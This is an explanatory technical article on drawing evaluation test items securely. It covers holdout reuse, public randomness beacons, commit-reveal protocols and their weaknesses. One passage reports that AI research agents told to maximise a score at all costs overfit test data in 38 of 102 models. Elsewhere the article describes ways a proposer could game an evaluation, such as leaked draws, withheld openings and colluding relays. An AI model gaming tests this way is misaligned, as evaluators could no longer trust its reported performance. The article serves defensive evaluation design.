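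This is harmless if the pool is a complete list of requirements, but it matters if the pool is meant to represent a wider range of tasks. Suppose a candidate can do 60% of such tasks, and the proposer adds a stored answer for every item seen so far. After 10 draws, the candidate will average 86% on the next one, and after 22 draws 96%, although it is no better at tasks outside the pool.

The evaluator could draw each item only once, but the pool would then last for only ten evaluations. If the pool is public, the later draws also become predictable. Only 200 items remain before the ninth draw, so each has an even chance of being chosen, and before the tenth the proposer knows the whole list. If the pool is secret, elimination doesn't help the proposer, who has never seen the remaining items.

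Even secret test items become less reliable if the evaluator reports detailed results, because proposers can keep whichever changes raise the score, including those that only suit the particular items in the pool. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with an experiment on random data. The experiment used 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout, kept back for testing. Each example had 10,000 numerical attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both sets, built a classifier from them, and tested it on the same holdout, where it appeared to be over 63% accurate.

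### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout and gives away as little as possible. Applied to a test pool, it needs a secret pool and some other estimate of the candidate's score, for example from public practice items. It works as follows:

1. The proposer submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its average score on both the practice items and the secret pool.
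2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, with some random noise added to the comparison, the algorithm returns the practice score. The proposer learns only that the secret score is similar.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the secret score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

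In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true average until practice scores have been clearly wrong B times. The number of questions can be enormous, because questions where the practice and secret scores agree don't count toward B. The guarantee requires that the secret items be independent random samples from the tasks of interest, and that the proposer learn about them only through the algorithm.

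The guarantee also requires a very large pool. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem's constants require about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues say the values needed for the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used more relaxed settings in their experiment. An evaluator with a pool of 1,000 items would be relying on the experiment, not the theorem. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis (2019)* later derived explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout.

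Newer methods limit the answer to a single bit or a simple decision. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI research agents submit up to 50 models and told them only whether each one beat the best so far. If there can be at most seven improvements, there are at most about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the last improvement. Adding the chances of error across these sequences limits the overall error, just as adding chances limits the value of g tries. With 5,000 test items, all the recorded scores are within 4.7 points of the true values with 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 10.5 points. The agents did at least as well on all eight datasets as agents that saw full scores.

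Bertran and colleagues also review evidence that reusing a test set does less harm in practice than it could in theory. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, scores fell, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones. A review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions found little serious overfitting. But the people in these studies were mostly trying to build good models, whereas a proposer may be trying to pass by any means. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents direct access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded models scored over 10% better on that data than on fresh data.

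*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE for systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, an AI model proposes several changes, and REUSE compares them with the current version on a fixed secret test set. It reports only which change it has accepted, if any. To keep the total risk of accepting a useless change below a chosen level, such as 5%, it divides that risk among all the comparisons that could arise from any sequence of earlier decisions.

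Sun and colleagues ran this for 200 rounds on a forest-cover classification task, repeating the experiment 30 times with each of two test-set sizes. With 2,000 test items, accepting the best-scoring change led to 75 false improvements, or 19% of the changes accepted, while REUSE accepted none. Both methods ended with a true gain of about 7 points. A cruder correction, which divides the permitted risk equally among all planned comparisons, also avoided false improvements but gained only 2.35 points. The experiment covered only one task, and a small language model proposed the changes.

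The drawback of REUSE is that the evidence it requires keeps rising. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect. With 1,000 test items, eight proposals a round and versions that give different results on 10% of items, that gain is about 4 points in the first round and about 8.5 points by round 100, after three accepted changes. A 5-point improvement that late would probably be missed.

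Random draws can help protect a secret pool. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proves that a pool stays representative if each question uses a fresh random sample of it and the answer has only a few possible values. For T questions that each use w items, the pool needs to grow in proportion to w√T, whereas using new items every time takes wT. For 100 evaluations of 100 tests each, using new tests every time would require a pool of 10,000. Under Blanc's result, the pool would need 1,000 tests multiplied by a constant that depends on the method and the number of possible answers.

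However, Blanc assumes that the proposer sees only the answer. A public seed and drawing rule also reveal which item numbers ran each time, so the proof does not directly cover a draw that outsiders can check. An evaluator who wants both public verification and a long-lived secret pool still has to limit the number of evaluations or replace items after repeated use.

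## Taking the seed from a public beacon

Once the statement S names a future round of a public beacon, the evaluator only has to wait for the value. The beacon's operators don't need to know who uses it, and a relying party can later fetch the same round and repeat the draw. Everyone still has to trust the operators to keep each value secret until its scheduled time.

### NIST's beacon

NIST alone operates its beacon, which it started in 2013 and moved to the present format in 2018. Every 60 seconds the beacon publishes a pulse with 512 random bits, a sequence number, a timestamp and a digital signature. According to NIST, the random bits combine the output of at least two generators, so a fault in one doesn't spoil the result. One of NIST's generators works by detecting photons.

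Each pulse also contains the hash of the previous pulse. To replace yesterday's noon pulse, NIST would also have to replace the 12:01 pulse, which contains the noon pulse's hash, and every pulse since. Anyone who had kept a single later pulse could expose the change. Following the chain minute by minute is slow, since NIST published more than two million pulses between 2013 and 2018. The current format therefore includes shortcuts, and NIST calculates that fewer than 200 pulses are enough to link any two published 50 years apart.

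The signature and the chain show who published each value and in what order, but not who knew a value early. NIST calls the operating rules that outsiders cannot check "beacon promises". They include keeping an accurate clock and combining several generators. An insider who broke these promises could compute pulses in advance and sell them to a proposer. Dharanikota and colleagues rated this kind of leak close to the top of their danger scale.

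The present format lets the operator limit how far ahead an insider can compute pulses. The operator can schedule the insertion of an unpredictable outside value, such as a lottery result, and nobody can compute the pulses beyond that point until the value is known. An insider can still compute the pulses between one insertion and the next in advance.

In each pulse, NIST also commits to the random number for the next one. This stops an insider from swapping the number at the last moment, but it also means the number exists at least a minute before its release. An evaluator who worries about insiders should therefore freeze the candidate well before the named pulse.

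### drand and the League of Entropy

drand is software that lets many operators run one beacon together, so that no single operator knows a value early. The main drand networks belong to the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations. Protocol Labs, Cloudflare, EPFL, Kudelski Security and the University of Chile founded it in 2019, and about a year later it turned the research network into a production service, according to Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*.

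The operators use a threshold signature. They share one secret key in such a way that any group above a certain size can sign with it, while a smaller group can do nothing. Nobody ever holds the whole key. drand's *Concepts* sets out the procedure:

1. The operators run a joint protocol that gives each of them a share of the secret key and gives the public one matching public key.
2. When a round is due, each operator signs the same input with its share and broadcasts the resulting partial signature.
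3. Anyone who has collected enough partial signatures combines them into one full signature and checks it against the public key.
4. The random value is the hash of the full signature.

A toy example with three operators and a threshold of two shows how the shares combine. Let the secret key be 5, and let operator x hold the share 5 + 3x. The three shares are then 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them determine the straight line and therefore the key, while one share alone fits every possible key. For each round, the software turns the round number into a point H on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the multiplier from the result. The operators publish 8H, 11H and 14H. They can be combined as follows:

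- operators 1 and 2: 2 × 8H − 11H = 5H
- operators 1 and 3: (3 × 8H − 14H)/2 = 5H
- operators 2 and 3: 3 × 11H − 2 × 14H = 5H

Every pair gets the same signature, 5H, without any operator revealing a share. The real system uses a higher-degree curve instead of a straight line, so determining the key takes more shares.

The signature scheme, called BLS after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, allows only one valid signature for each input and public key. The League therefore fixes the value of every future round when it creates its key, although nobody can compute those values without enough shares. An operator who dislikes a value can refuse to sign, but the other operators will still produce the same value.

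The threshold must be more than half the operators. According to the cryptographer Joseph Bonneau's *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (2025), the League had 20 nodes (the operators' servers) in March 2025 and needed 11 of them to sign. Any 11 would produce the same signature. The current operators can also "reshare" the key to a new group without changing the public key. The League of Entropy's funding milestones, which include *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, list a resharing for every quarter of 2026. An evaluator should therefore look up the current members and threshold and record them with the draw.

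If eleven of the 20 operators colluded, they could compute every future value in advance. If ten refused to sign, the beacon would stop, because it needs eleven signatures. Bonneau notes that even a dishonest majority cannot choose the values, only predict them or stall the beacon. But prediction could still be enough to manipulate a draw of tests. A colluding group that knows R before the evaluator publishes S can help the evaluator try different wordings of S until Hash(S || R) gives a convenient list.

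Bonneau also points out that such a beacon does not recover from a compromise. Resharing gives the operators new shares of the same key, so it does not help once someone has reconstructed that key. The League would have to create a new key, and every user would need the new public key.

The League's original network produces a value every 30 seconds, and its newer network, quicknet, produces one every three seconds. Quicknet's operators sign only the round number, so each round can be checked on its own. In the original network, each round also depends on the previous round's signature.

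### CURBy

The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, derives randomness from quantum physics and records each step so that outsiders can check the order of the steps. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how CURBy works. The team published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in June 2025.

NIST's laboratory in Boulder produces pairs of entangled photons and sends the photons in each pair to separate stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are in flight, each station randomly chooses one of two ways to measure its photon. The stations' results are correlated in a way that no plan made in advance could produce unless a signal travelled between the stations faster than light. This experiment, called a Bell test, shows that the results did not exist before the measurement, and the conclusion doesn't depend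 on trusting the photon source or knowing exactly how it works.

The laboratory runs 15 million trials in about a minute and publishes a hash of the data. Computers at the university then check whether the results contain enough unpredictability, and distil them into 512 almost perfectly random bits. Distilling needs a separate random seed, which comes from drand. The university commits to its method of analysis before the test starts, and to all the other inputs before drand publishes the seed. The three parties record their steps in five hash chains that include each other's hashes, so anyone rewriting the record would have to alter the other parties' chains as well.

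This division of work makes it hard for one party to steer the result. Insiders in Boulder could pick photon data that produced the result they wanted only if they also knew the coming drand value. They may still learn the result slightly early, because anyone who holds the raw data can compute it as soon as drand publishes its value. Users also have to trust that the laboratory's recording equipment is secure and that its clocks and distance measurements are accurate.

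In its first 40 days, CURBy produced a pulse in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts (99.7%), or about 186 pulses a day. Software errors in the timing equipment caused most of the failures. A pulse normally took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes, but the Bell test runs for only about 17 hours a day because the detectors' cooling system has to be recycled. A request that arrives during the break takes about seven hours.

An evaluator cannot name a CURBy pulse by the minute, as with NIST's beacon. The statement has to name something like the first pulse requested after a certain time, and has to say what happens if that attempt fails. (The university also runs a conventional beacon, modelled on NIST's, which publishes every minute.)

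### Rolling dice in front of witnesses

A physical draw can replace a beacon if the people who need convincing can attend. In 2006 the computer scientists Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill proposed that election officials choose precincts for auditing by rolling ten-sided dice. Each die gives one decimal digit, so three dice can select one test from a pool of 1,000. Drawing 100 different tests would take about 105 rolls of the three dice, because some numbers would repeat.

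It is quicker to roll the dice once and use the digits as a seed. Rivest (2008), in *A "Sum of Square Roots" (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, suggested rolling fifteen dice in a public ceremony. A fixed formula combines the digits with each precinct's number to give a value between 0 and 1. For a 5% audit, officials check every precinct whose value is 0.05 or less. Fifteen digits provide about 50 random bits. Rolling 78 dice for a full 256-bit seed would be tedious but possible. Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, warned that the small seeds people naturally choose give an attacker an advantage.

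Dice raise practical questions that a beacon avoids. If someone throws fifteen dice together, the seed can depend on the order in which an official reads them, so the rule should assign each colour to a position or require one roll at a time. It should also specify when a die that lands against a wall counts. Cordero (2006) reported in *Election Audits* that some election officials feared an association with gambling, while others embraced the idea of using dice. Academics nevertheless recommended ten-sided dice to a California working group that was re-examining the state's audit law, according to Capitol Weekly's *When Dungeons & Dragons meets California elections*.

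The proposer and the relying party can watch the roll, so they do not need to trust a distant operator. Anyone who was not there has to rely on the witnesses' word or a video, because there is no signature to check the digits against.

### Naming, fetching and checking a round

With a beacon, the evaluator's part of the work is short:

1. Choose a future round and name it in S, together with the beacon's public key and the rule for turning the published value into R.
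2. Publish S and wait.
3. Fetch the round from the beacon's website, or from anyone who has a copy.
4. Verify the signature with the public key named in S.
5. Check that the signed round is the one named in S.
6. Compute the seed, draw the tests, and save the complete round with the results.

drand numbers its rounds so that anyone can work out when a round is due. Round 1 appears at a published starting time, and

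round = ⌊(time − starting time) / period⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. On a network with a three-second period, the round that appears exactly one hour after the start is number 1,201. An evaluator who wants to allow ten minutes between publishing S and drawing the tests adds 200 to the current round number. The ten minutes leave time for outsiders to record when S appeared, and for clocks that are slightly wrong.

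The rule also has to name the hash function, because drand's specification uses SHA-256 but lets applications choose any secure one. S should also include the beacon's public key, because drand operators run several networks, each with its own key and its own value for a given round number.

Step 5 is easy to forget because an old value also has a valid signature. If an evaluator's software accepted any genuine round, a cheat could search the archive for a favourable one. A candidate that fails 100 of 1,000 tests would pass every test in a random draw of 100 about once in 68,000 draws. Quicknet publishes 28,800 rounds a day, so two and a half days of old rounds would, on average, contain one that gives the candidate a perfect score. With quicknet, software can do steps 4 and 5 together by checking the signature against the round number in S.

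Users can request a pulse from NIST's website by its time, in milliseconds since the start of 1970, or by its position in the chain. NIST explains on the beacon's page that if there is no pulse at the requested time, the site may return the next closest one. A program that doesn't compare the returned pulse's timestamp with S could therefore use the wrong pulse without anyone noticing.

NIST also warns users not to use beacon values as secret keys, because the values are public. For the same reason, the holder of a private pool needs a private source for the salts that hide its items. The beacon value should still determine which items to open.

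### Evaluators without internet access

Evaluators may keep test machines off the internet so that a candidate can't look up answers or send the tests to its maker. Such a machine can still use a beacon if a relay, such as another computer or a person with a memory stick, brings it the value. The machine needs the beacon's public key and the named round number from the start. It can then check whether the value is genuine, even if the relay is dishonest.

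A dishonest relay cannot invent a value, because it cannot produce the signature, and it cannot pass off another round as the named one if the machine checks the round number. It can, however, withhold the value. This only causes a delay if the machine keeps waiting, but if the machine moves on to the next round after a timeout, the relay can work out the draw from each value and deliver only one that suits the proposer. A relay that can suppress four rounds gives the proposer five draws, which raises the chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.88 for the candidate with ten faults in a pool of 1,000. The drawing rule should therefore require the named round, however late it arrives. A second, independent relay also helps, since only one relay needs to deliver the value honestly.

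The relay can also read the value before the test machine does and tell the proposer which tests are coming. This is harmless if the frozen candidate is already on the test machine, but if the candidate is a model running on the proposer's own servers, the proposer has time to change it.

The machine's clock is a less obvious weak point. Suppose the clock is an hour slow and the machine chooses a round that it believes is ten minutes away. That round appeared fifty minutes ago, so the relay can reveal the draw to the proposer before the candidate is frozen. A relay that sets the machine's clock can arrange this deliberately. Fetching the latest round only partly helps. A valid signature shows that the signed round's time has arrived, but the relay may be withholding newer rounds. The evaluator can avoid the problem by having S published outside, with a date that others can confirm, before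 the named round is due.

The evaluator must not get the public key on the day of the draw from the relay that supplies the beacon value. A relay that supplies both can make up its own beacon, and every check will succeed. The evaluator should install the key beforehand and compare it with copies from several places.

### One draw for many auditors

A beacon value can also serve many evaluators at once. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) work out how a model's owner can test it on a publicly chosen set of inputs, and how any number of auditors can then check the results with little work. They name the League of Entropy's beacon as a possible source of the random value.

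The method applies to synthetic test inputs, which a public program generates from random numbers. The parties first fix the program, the model, the scoring rules and how to derive the random numbers. A later beacon value determines all the inputs. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports the results, and each auditor re-runs only a few.

The amount of work depends on how finely the auditors want to distinguish true claims from false ones. Suppose an owner claims that a model is 90% accurate. The auditors want to accept the claim if the true figure is within 1 point of it and reject it if the figure is more than 6 points away. The gap g between the two limits is 5 points, or 0.05. For a single claim, the number of inputs in a closely related protocol in the paper is

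m = 8 ln(2/δ) / g²

where δ is the permitted chance that the sample misrepresents the model by more than a quarter of the gap. With δ = 0.05, the owner has to run 11,805 inputs.

An auditor needs to run far fewer inputs than the owner. In the simplest version, the owner hands over the result for every input, and the auditor checks that their average fits the claim. If the average fits but the claim is false by more than 6 points and the sample is representative, the owner must have misreported more than 1.25% of the results. An auditor who re-runs 239 inputs chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false result. Halving the gap would quadruple the owner's work but only double the auditor's. The owner can also use the same outputs for several scoring rules, because the required number of inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

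Auditors choose which inputs to re-run in a second draw, which must also be unpredictable. Couteau and colleagues stress that the public value cannot be used for both draws. If the owner knew which 239 results an auditor would check, it could report those correctly and invent the rest. The auditor must therefore use fresh randomness to choose them after the owner has handed over the results.

The proof assumes that the owner cannot change the model after learning the inputs, so the model must be frozen first, as in an ordinary draw. The inputs become public once the beacon publishes the seed, so a later version of the model would need a new round, or the owner could tune it to the old inputs. The result applies only to inputs like those the program generates, which may differ from what real users type. For real data, the auditors would have to trust someone to collect and publish the set.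 The work is theoretical, and Couteau and colleagues do not present it as a complete auditing system.

Couteau and colleagues treat a beacon or lottery as safe if nobody taking part in the audit has a feasible and worthwhile way to steer it. They consider lotteries good candidates because anyone who could rig one would normally do so to win money. By this standard, a source safe enough for a routine test may not be for a test that determines whether a company can sell its main product.

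### When a beacon fails, changes or closes

Beacons have been fairly reliable in ordinary operation. On 28 February 2026, the League's status page listed 100.0% uptime for its main network over the previous 90 days, and drand listed no incidents in the last two weeks of that period. The operators report the uptime figure themselves, and an outage of about an hour could still round to 100.0%. NIST's longest known gap was during the government shutdown of 2018–19. In December 2025, a failure affected NIST's internet time servers at Gaithersburg, where an atomic clock jumped by about 10 milliseconds, according to the NIST notice *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (2025). The notice concerns the time service, not the beacon. A beacon needs an accurate clock, but a 10-millisecond error makes no practical difference when pulses are a minute apart.

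Software flaws can do more damage than outages because users may not notice them. In June 2024, version 2 of drand introduced a flaw that could have let a single operator recover the League's whole secret key, as McClurg explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*. Each node accepts some commands only from its own operator, and other messages from the rest of the network. Version 2 put both on the same connection, so one operator could issue commands on behalf of the others. A rogue operator could have started a resharing, accepted the new terms in everyone's name, and removed some of the other nodes. By repeating this, it could have lowered the threshold until its own nodes were enough to reconstruct the key.

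A League member who was writing another version of the software reported the flaw on 18 February 2025, and the maintainers released a fix the next day. McClurg writes that an attack would have been immediately obvious to many people, and that the maintainers know none happened on any major installation. This is plausible because other operators would have seen their nodes drop out. Outsiders who saw only the published values could not have confirmed it, since signatures made with a stolen key look the same as any others.

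For eight months, the requirement for eleven separate organisations to collude offered less protection than it appeared to, because the organisations, though independent, ran the same software. Reviewers had read every line of the new version and outside experts had audited its cryptography, but the fault was in how the parts communicated, within a change of about 70,000 lines. McClurg adds that the project had not been able to fund rewards for people who report flaws.

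A beacon can also shut down. The League launched a network called fastnet in March 2023, and users soon discovered that its signatures did not follow a forthcoming technical standard. This would have made the network awkward to use with other software, though it was not a security problem. Romailler reports in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that the League voted to launch quicknet as a replacement, cut fastnet from 21 nodes to 14, and shut it down in December 2023. The members would then delete their key shares so that nobody could produce more rounds.

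The League could not warn its users individually because it doesn't know who they are. An evaluator who had named a fastnet round in 2024 would have waited for a value that could never appear. Anyone with the old public key can still verify the rounds fastnet published before it closed, so the closure did not invalidate finished draws. Romailler advises users to always have a way to move to another network. For an evaluation, this means naming the second network in S, along with a condition for switching that neither the evaluator nor the proposer can trigger, such as the League's announcement that the first network has closed.

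Old records can become harder to check even while a beacon keeps running. NIST changed the signing key of its first beacon in May 2017 and warns that not all of that version's records will now validate. A relying party checking a draw from those years may find that a genuine pulse fails validation. An evaluator can guard against this by saving the full pulse, signature and certificate on the day of the draw, and giving copies to the relying parties while the records still validate.

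## Making the seed jointly by commit-reveal

A proposer and an evaluator who don't want to depend on a beacon can make the seed themselves. Each contributes a secret number, and neither can work out the seed from their own number alone:

1. They publish the statement S, which now also sets a deadline for each of the following steps.
2. Each side picks a random 256-bit number and a random salt, and publishes the commitment hash(name, salt, number).
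3. Once both commitments are public, the evaluator opens its commitment by publishing its salt and number. The proposer then does the same.
4. Anyone can check the openings against the commitments and compute the seed Z = Hash(S || a || b), where a is the proposer's number and b is the evaluator's.

One honest party is enough to make the seed unpredictable. Suppose each side picks a single digit and the seed is the last digit of the sum. If the proposer commits to 7 and the evaluator picks at random, all ten seeds are equally likely, because each of the evaluator's digits gives a different seed. The same holds for any other digit the proposer picks, so trying many numbers before committing doesn't help. The commitments prevent a last-draw attack, because neither side can change its digit after seeing the other's.

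If the two sides collude, they can search for a pair of numbers that selects easy tests. A relying party who trusts neither side can contribute a third number.

A random 256-bit number is too hard to guess even without a salt, but people often choose shorter numbers, which the salt protects from guessing. The salt needs a fixed length, because otherwise a party could commit to the string "1234" and later open it either as salt 12 and number 34 or as salt 123 and number 4.

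The commitment includes the party's name to prevent copying. Without the name, a proposer could publish a copy of the evaluator's commitment, wait for the evaluator to open it, and then reveal the same salt and number. If the rule combined the two numbers by subtracting one from the other, the seed would always be zero, and the proposer would know this in advance.

### The last party to open

After the evaluator opens its commitment, only the proposer knows both numbers. It can compute the seed, list the 100 tests and run the frozen candidate on them in private. If the candidate fails, the proposer can refuse to open its own commitment and blame a crash or a lost file.

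If a refusal leads to a fresh draw, the proposer gets a second try. For a candidate with ten faults in a pool of 1,000, that raises the chance of escape from 0.35 to 1 − 0.653^2, or about 0.57. Computing the seed from the evaluator's number alone after a refusal is no better, because the proposer can then compare the two draws and choose one.

Either side can wait for the other's message before sending its own, so asking both to open at the same moment doesn't solve the problem. Reversing the order gives the advantage to the evaluator, who may want the candidate to fail. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomising the order in which the parties open. This makes it harder for a party to plan on opening last, but one of them still does.

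With more parties, a group that reveals its numbers last can choose which of them to withhold. If the seed is then computed without the withheld numbers, a group of k can choose among 2^k possible seeds. Bonneau describes all beacons that several parties run together as essentially patches against this attack.

### Cleve's theorem

Manuel Blum posed the two-party problem in 1982 as flipping a coin by telephone. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of ordinary messages can solve it completely if the honest party must end up with a result even when the other quits. In a protocol with r rounds, where each party sends one message per round and honest parties always agree, one of them can shift the other's result by at least

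bias = 1/(8r + 2)

The bias is the distance between the probability of heads and 1/2. With ten rounds, one party can achieve a bias of at least 1/82, or 1.2 percentage points. Plain commit-reveal allows a much larger bias than this minimum. If the last party can refuse to reveal once and get a fresh toss, it wins 75% of the time, a bias of 25 points.

Cleve's proof uses the answer each party would give at each step if the other quit then. These fallback answers are independent before the parties exchange any messages and always agree by the end, so at some step one party's fallback must carry information about the result that the other's doesn't yet. A cheating party can follow the protocol until that step and check its own fallback. If it likes the answer, it sends one more message before quitting; otherwise it quits at once. Cleve lists 4r + 1 cheating strategies, nearly all of this kind,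 and shows that their average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them must achieve that much bias.

Extra rounds can make quitting less useful. In a protocol that Cleve describes, B first sends A a list of encrypted random bits. In each round, A sends a random bit and B then reveals the key to one of the encrypted bits. Each pair of bits gives one vote, and the majority decides the toss. If B quits, A fills in the missing bits at random, so B can suppress only one vote that it has seen. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Later protocols come closer to Cleve's limit.

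The theorem also applies to seeds, because the first bit of an unbiased seed would be an unbiased coin toss. Cleve extends the result to larger groups in which half the parties may cheat. If fewer than half cheat, known protocols reduce the bias to a negligible level. With a proposer and an evaluator, one cheater is half the group, so they need to change what happens after a refusal, bring in more parties, or make the seed slow to compute.

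### Counting a refusal as a failure

The simplest remedy is a rule in S that a proposer who doesn't open by the deadline fails the evaluation. The proposer then gains nothing by refusing, and the chance of escape returns to 0.35. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule out this remedy, because the protocol no longer has to produce a seed after the proposer quits.

This works only if the evaluator opens first. If it refuses to open, it does so without having seen the proposer's number, so it can't know which draw it is rejecting and a fresh draw is harmless. If the evaluator opened last, S would need a rule for its refusal too. A friendly evaluator could pass any candidate by staying silent if refusal counted as a pass, and a hostile one could use silence to fail any candidate if it counted as a failure. Opening first doesn't help if the proposer secretly tells the evaluator its number, because the evaluator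 can then refuse on the proposer's behalf.

The main drawback is that an honest proposer fails if it loses its salt or its internet connection. A deadline of several days reduces this risk, and is safe if the evaluator already holds the candidate. But if the model runs on the proposer's own servers, a long deadline also gives the proposer time to adapt it to the tests. Both sides should post their openings in a public place that records the time, so the evaluator can't pretend an opening never arrived.

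A proposer whose candidate would fail anyway may still refuse in order to hide the result. The evaluator should therefore publish refusals as failures and count them towards any limit on attempts.

Cryptographers have studied this weaker goal, in which a party can still disrupt the toss but has no reason to. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, note that earlier protocols achieve it even against majority coalitions, but only in certain settings, such as when each player prefers exactly one outcome. They study players with arbitrary preferences, which is closer to a draw of tests, where a proposer may be happy with millions of lists and may like some more than others.

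### Deposits

If the parties need a seed despite a refusal, they can make refusal expensive. Each party pays a deposit with its commitment and gets the money back when it opens the commitment. A party that doesn't open loses its deposit, and the others start again. Bonneau considers this method efficient and easy to implement.

The deposit has to exceed the value of a fresh draw to the proposer. Suppose a pass is worth $10 million to the proposer and the candidate has ten faults. Refusing to reveal after a bad draw gives the proposer another 35% chance of passing, worth $3.5 million, so a smaller deposit won't deter refusal. A candidate with only one fault passes 90% of draws, which raises the value of a fresh draw to $9 million. Since the evaluator doesn't know how many faults there are, the deposit should be as large as the full value of a pass.

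Bonneau notes that an attacker's gain is hard to put a limit on when several applications rely on the same random value. Parties also have to lock up a deposit, and they lose it if their computer fails at the wrong moment, because nobody can reliably tell an accident from a refusal. The evaluator shouldn't receive a forfeited deposit, since that would give it a reason to block the proposer's opening.

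### Recovering a missing number

A larger group can instead make refusal pointless by giving the others a way to reconstruct the missing number. Suppose the proposer, the evaluator, a regulator and two customers make a seed together, and any three of them can recover a number:

1. Each party commits to its number, splits it into five shares, and sends one encrypted share to each party. It also publishes a proof that the shares match the commitment, so that nobody can hand out useless ones.
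2. The parties open their commitments.
3. If someone refuses, any three of the others combine their shares and compute the missing number.

The seed is the same whether or not the proposer opens its commitment. The shares work like those in drand's threshold signatures, but here the parties contribute new randomness each time instead of relying on one long-lived key.

This remedy depends on an honest majority. Three colluding members could reconstruct the other two numbers before anyone reveals a number, and learn the seed early. If they can do this before committing to their own numbers, they can also choose the seed. Three members who refuse to cooperate can block recovery, because the remaining two don't have enough shares. The method can't work with only two parties. If one share is enough to recover a number, each party learns the other's number immediately. If recovery takes two shares,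 either party can still block the draw by refusing to cooperate.

The number of messages grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Five parties send 20 shares in total, while fifty send 2,450.

### Delay functions

A delay function is a calculation that takes a long time even on a fast computer, because each step needs the result of the one before. If the parties compute the seed by running their numbers through such a function, the last party to contribute can't learn the seed before the deadline for contributing.

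Repeated squaring is the usual example of a delay function. If we start with 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 91, the first squaring gives 25. The second gives 625, which leaves 79, and the third leaves 53. A real delay function uses much larger numbers and a very long chain of squarings. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. With a verifiable delay function, whoever does the calculation also produces a short proof that others can check quickly.

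The parties don't even need commitments. Bonneau describes a 2015 design called Unicorn:

1. Everyone publishes a random number before a deadline.
2. The parties combine the numbers that arrived in time and run the delay function on the result.
3. The output is the seed.

Suppose the parties have one minute to contribute their numbers, and the delay function takes an hour on the evaluator's computer. After seeing the evaluator's number, the proposer can still choose its own number or send nothing, but it must do so without knowing what seed will result. Even with a computer ten times as fast, it would need six minutes to compute the seed for any one choice.

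The method works even if only one party is honest. This doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, because his model assumes that dishonest parties have time to compute their fallback answers before deciding whether to continue. Bonneau and three co-authors proved in 2025 that some form of delay is necessary if most parties may be dishonest. Their proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time.

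The drawback is that the parties have to wait while someone does the calculation. A party with a faster computer learns the seed sooner. In the example, the proposer would know the tests 54 minutes before the evaluator, so it must no longer be able to change the candidate by then. Security also depends on relatively new assumptions about which calculations nobody can speed up. In the squaring example, anyone who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 can take a shortcut. The blockchain Chia, which has used a delay function since 2021, does its squaring in a different mathematical structure for which nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

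A variant called Bicorn avoids the delay when everyone cooperates. The parties open their numbers as usual and run the slow calculation only if someone refuses.

### Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum, a large blockchain, is the best-studied example of the last-revealer problem. Its validators lock up money as a stake and take turns adding blocks of transactions. One validator may add a block in each 12-second slot, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. A shared random value called RANDAO determines which validator gets each slot, with each validator's chance proportional to its stake.

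Each validator updates RANDAO by signing the current epoch number and mixing in the signature's hash. There is only one valid signature for each validator and epoch, so the validator's public key acts as a commitment. The validator can't choose what to contribute, but it can withhold its block and leave RANDAO unchanged. It then loses the block reward, which serves the same purpose as a lost deposit.

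A validator or group under common control that holds the last two slots of an epoch can choose from four values by publishing both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. If it holds the last k slots, it can choose from 2^k values. The value at the end of the epoch determines who gets the slots in the epoch after next.

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much a manipulator could gain if everyone else were honest. They treated the problem as a repeated game in which the manipulator chooses between blocks now and a better position later. For a manipulator with 20% of the stake, for example, holding the last slot of an epoch is worth about 0.9 blocks more in the long run than not holding it. They found the best strategy for each size of stake:

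| Share of stake | Share of slots used with the best strategy | Gain over honest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 6.6% |

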